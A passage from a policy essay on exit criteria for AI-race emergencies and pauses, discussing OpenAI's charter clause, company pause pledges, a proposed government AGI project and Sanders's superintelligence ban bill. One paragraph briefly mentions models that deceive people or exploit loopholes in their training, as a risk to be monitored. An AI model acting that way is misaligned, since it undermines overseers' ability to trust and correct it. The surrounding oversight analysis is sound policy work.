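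Publishing an exit criterion based on America's lead over China creates a serious problem, because China can read it too and could manipulate the measured lead. Suppose the White House announced that safety exemptions would end once American models were nine months ahead. China could keep its best models secret, let the measured lead grow, and release them after American companies had slowed down. Officials could reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by also counting China's chips, which are harder to hide than a finished model.

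With a halt, the argument for secrecy mostly fails, because China can't meet a condition it doesn't know about. A published condition works as an offer, like Bush's demands to the Taliban in 2001. If China "gamed" the condition by letting inspectors into its data centers, the condition would have achieved its purpose.

### Companies that promised to stop

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter with something close to an exit criterion for a race. OpenAI was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become a competition without time for safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

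The clause is unusual because it lets a race end without a defeat. OpenAI would join the leader, and neither would have to hurry because of the other. The clause also includes a probability and a time limit, and no government has set exit criteria that specific.

But the clause left OpenAI to decide whether another project shared its values and how likely that project was to succeed. It also applied only if the other project got close to AGI first. In a tight race, each company can believe it is slightly ahead, in which case none has to step aside. By September 2026, when Greg Brockman thought the AGI era might have begun with OpenAI's own model, this wording gave the company no reason to help anyone.

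The clause may in any case no longer apply. Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside. In them, OpenAI calls itself "a much larger force in the world" than it was a few years ago. The omission isn't a formal repeal, and Willison was still referring to the 2018 charter for OpenAI's definition of AGI that month, but a competitor would be unwise to rely on the old promise.

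OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of restraint. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), it called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as a call for AI companies to agree on those limits and to require safeguards before each step up in capability. This resembles Finke's relaxation conditions, with the companies moving up one level at a time. To apply the limits, the companies would have to agree on how to measure an AI against people, which they have not managed to do for AGI.

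Other companies have also published conditions for stopping. In August 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted several of them in a letter. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing any frontier AI that reached a critical level of risk it couldn't reduce. OpenAI had made a similar promise. Sanders argued that AI had now reached the critical threshold.

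The Daily Wire reports that Anthropic had already withdrawn its commitment in February 2026. Published criteria are still useful, even though the company that writes them can remove them. Sanders could quote the old wording against Anthropic only because Anthropic had published it. If the company had kept its criterion private, nobody outside would have known that it had changed.

Changing exit criteria can be justified when events overtake them. A condition written in 2018 for a small research laboratory may make little sense for one of the world's largest AI companies. Technical thresholds can also become outdated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, but predicts that models trained at that level will become more capable as methods improve. A threshold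 that was cautious in 2025 could be reckless by 2030, so the draft agreement lets governments change it.

### A project that can give up

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a safeguard for governments that resembles these company promises. She accepts that an American project would probably aim to build AGI before the country's adversaries do. But she wants its leaders to "retain the option" of abandoning that aim if they receive compelling evidence that nobody can build AGI safely in the time available.

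An option is useful only if someone has the information and authority to use it. She would have the project track, for example, how often its models deceive people or exploit loopholes in their training, and whether methods for preventing this keep working as the models grow. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, to give leaders some warning.

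Development would also stop at formal checkpoints until the team made a positive case that it was safe to continue. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model. Staff who disagreed could file complaints that had to be resolved, and a representative would protect their anonymity.

If the Manhattan Project had worked this way, Rotblat would have had somewhere to take his objection, and someone would have had to answer it. The proposal covers what to do if AGI proves too dangerous, but not what to do if the original reason for the project disappears, as the Manhattan Project's did when Germany turned out not to be building a bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse does propose a geopolitics division to track adversaries' progress and plan for crises such as a rival's development of AGI or the theft of the project's model.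 That division could easily also plan for the discovery that the rival isn't racing.

### Sanders's emergency

Vermont senator Bernie Sanders sees an emergency almost opposite to the one that supporters of a race describe. On December 2, 2026, he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency because people might lose control of it. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

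Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the speech had no legal effect because only a president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders was asking Congress to pass an ordinary law. His bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, but Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and he plans to reintroduce it in January.

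*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. The pause would last until a new federal agency was "up and running" and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would have to submit their plans in advance and get federal approval before releasing an advanced system to the public.

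By Finke's tests, the condition for ending the pause is highly verifiable, since anyone could see whether the agency existed and had issued its rules. It is less accurate, because an agency can issue rules that don't make AI safe. A president who disliked the pause could appoint people to write weak rules within weeks, and one who liked it could leave the rules unfinished for years. The bill would create a board of independent experts, but according to the sponsors' summary, the board could only advise. Congress could make both tactics harder by listing the dangers the rules must address and setting a deadline for issuing the rules.

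Sanders has improved on his earlier attempt at an exit criterion, which was part of a moratorium on new AI data centers that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. The moratorium would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that ensured Americans' safety and prosperity and "expressly" ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress can end any law by passing another, so this criterion added almost nothing. If Congress had passed the safety law but left out the sentence ending the moratorium, the moratorium could have continued by accident.

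The permanent ban doesn't need the same kind of exit criterion, because it isn't presented as temporary. Congress would adopt it by ordinary means and could repeal it the same way, as with a ban on biological weapons. But some supporters of a ban want it to be temporary. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This test is probably more accurate than the opening of an agency, but it is much harder to verify unless someone decides in advance which scientists to ask, what to ask them and how many must agree.

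It is less clear when the ban would start to apply. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. Sanders announced the bill on September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Someone who agreed with Brockman about Astra could argue that the bill would ban it immediately. The sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the threshold as exceeding human cognitive ability, which would cover fewer systems. The difference matters because a company that violated the ban could be dissolved and its staff imprisoned for up to 20 years.

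Giella reports that Sanders warned in his speech about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being as well as loss of control. Safety rules for advanced models might address his largest fear, but they wouldn't restore lost jobs. If the emergency includes all of these problems, it could outlast the pause by decades, much as Nitze's long list of threats could have justified almost any institution after the Cold War.

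The two emergencies can also make each other worse. An American pause would shrink the lead over China, which supporters of the race would take as proof that their emergency had worsened. If they then won an exemption from the pause, Sanders would have more reason for alarm. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one. If China and the United States both halted and could confirm it, the main reason for racing would be gone, along with much of the reason for alarm.

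### Keeping some of it secret

A government might accept all this and still insist on keeping its criteria for an AI race classified. That would be reasonable for some of the evidence, because announcing that China had fallen below a certain level of computing power might reveal how officials had counted its chips.

Those who invoke an emergency can usually publish the criterion for ending it and keep the evidence secret. They should not follow the example of NSC-68, whose conditions for ending the crisis stayed secret for 25 years.

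If a criterion can't be public, officials can still make it hard to alter unnoticed. They could write it down, add a long random number so that nobody could guess the text, and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole document. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so when the government released the document, anyone could confirm that it was the original. Until then, members of the congressional intelligence committees could read it and ask whether the condition had been met.

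This would prevent officials from quietly rewriting the criterion, but it would not show that they had applied it honestly. Someone outside the agencies involved has to see the evidence to check that. Britain has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior lawyer, who can read secret material and whose reports go to Parliament. The reviewer can't end any power, but ministers have to respond to someone who has seen the same evidence.

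The questions put to outside experts matter a great deal. Finke considers a council of experts that would estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe such as human extinction over the next 25 years. He expects governments to resist this, because they may be more or less cautious than the experts, or more worried about unemployment than about rogue AI. He thinks the council could instead judge progress on narrower questions chosen by the governments. In an AI race, outside experts could judge whether China had trained a model above a certain size in the past year. Elected politicians would still decide whether that finding made it safe to restore normal rules, and they would have to do so in public.

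### Changing the criteria in public

Some criteria will turn out to be wrong, so there has to be a way to change them. Convergence Analysis suggests that a good strategy will often be a set of conditional plans, with a different ending for each way the world might turn out. A government could announce, for example, that a six-month lead would be enough to end the emergency if AI progress continued at its present speed, but that it would need a different measure if AI began to do most AI research. Having planned for that change, it would have less excuse to improvise.

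No list of exit criteria will cover everything. The members of the Montreal Protocol have dealt with this by tightening its schedule several times since 1987, at meetings where each country could see what the others were proposing. A similar rule could govern changes to the criteria for an AI race emergency. Officials who wanted a new criterion would publish it beside the old one, explain what had changed, and state whether the emergency would already be over under the old wording. The old criterion would stay in force until Congress approved the new one.

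The statement about the old wording would be the most useful part. Under such a rule, American officials in 1945 would have had to tell the scientists who had joined to stop Hitler that he had been stopped, and then make the case for continuing.
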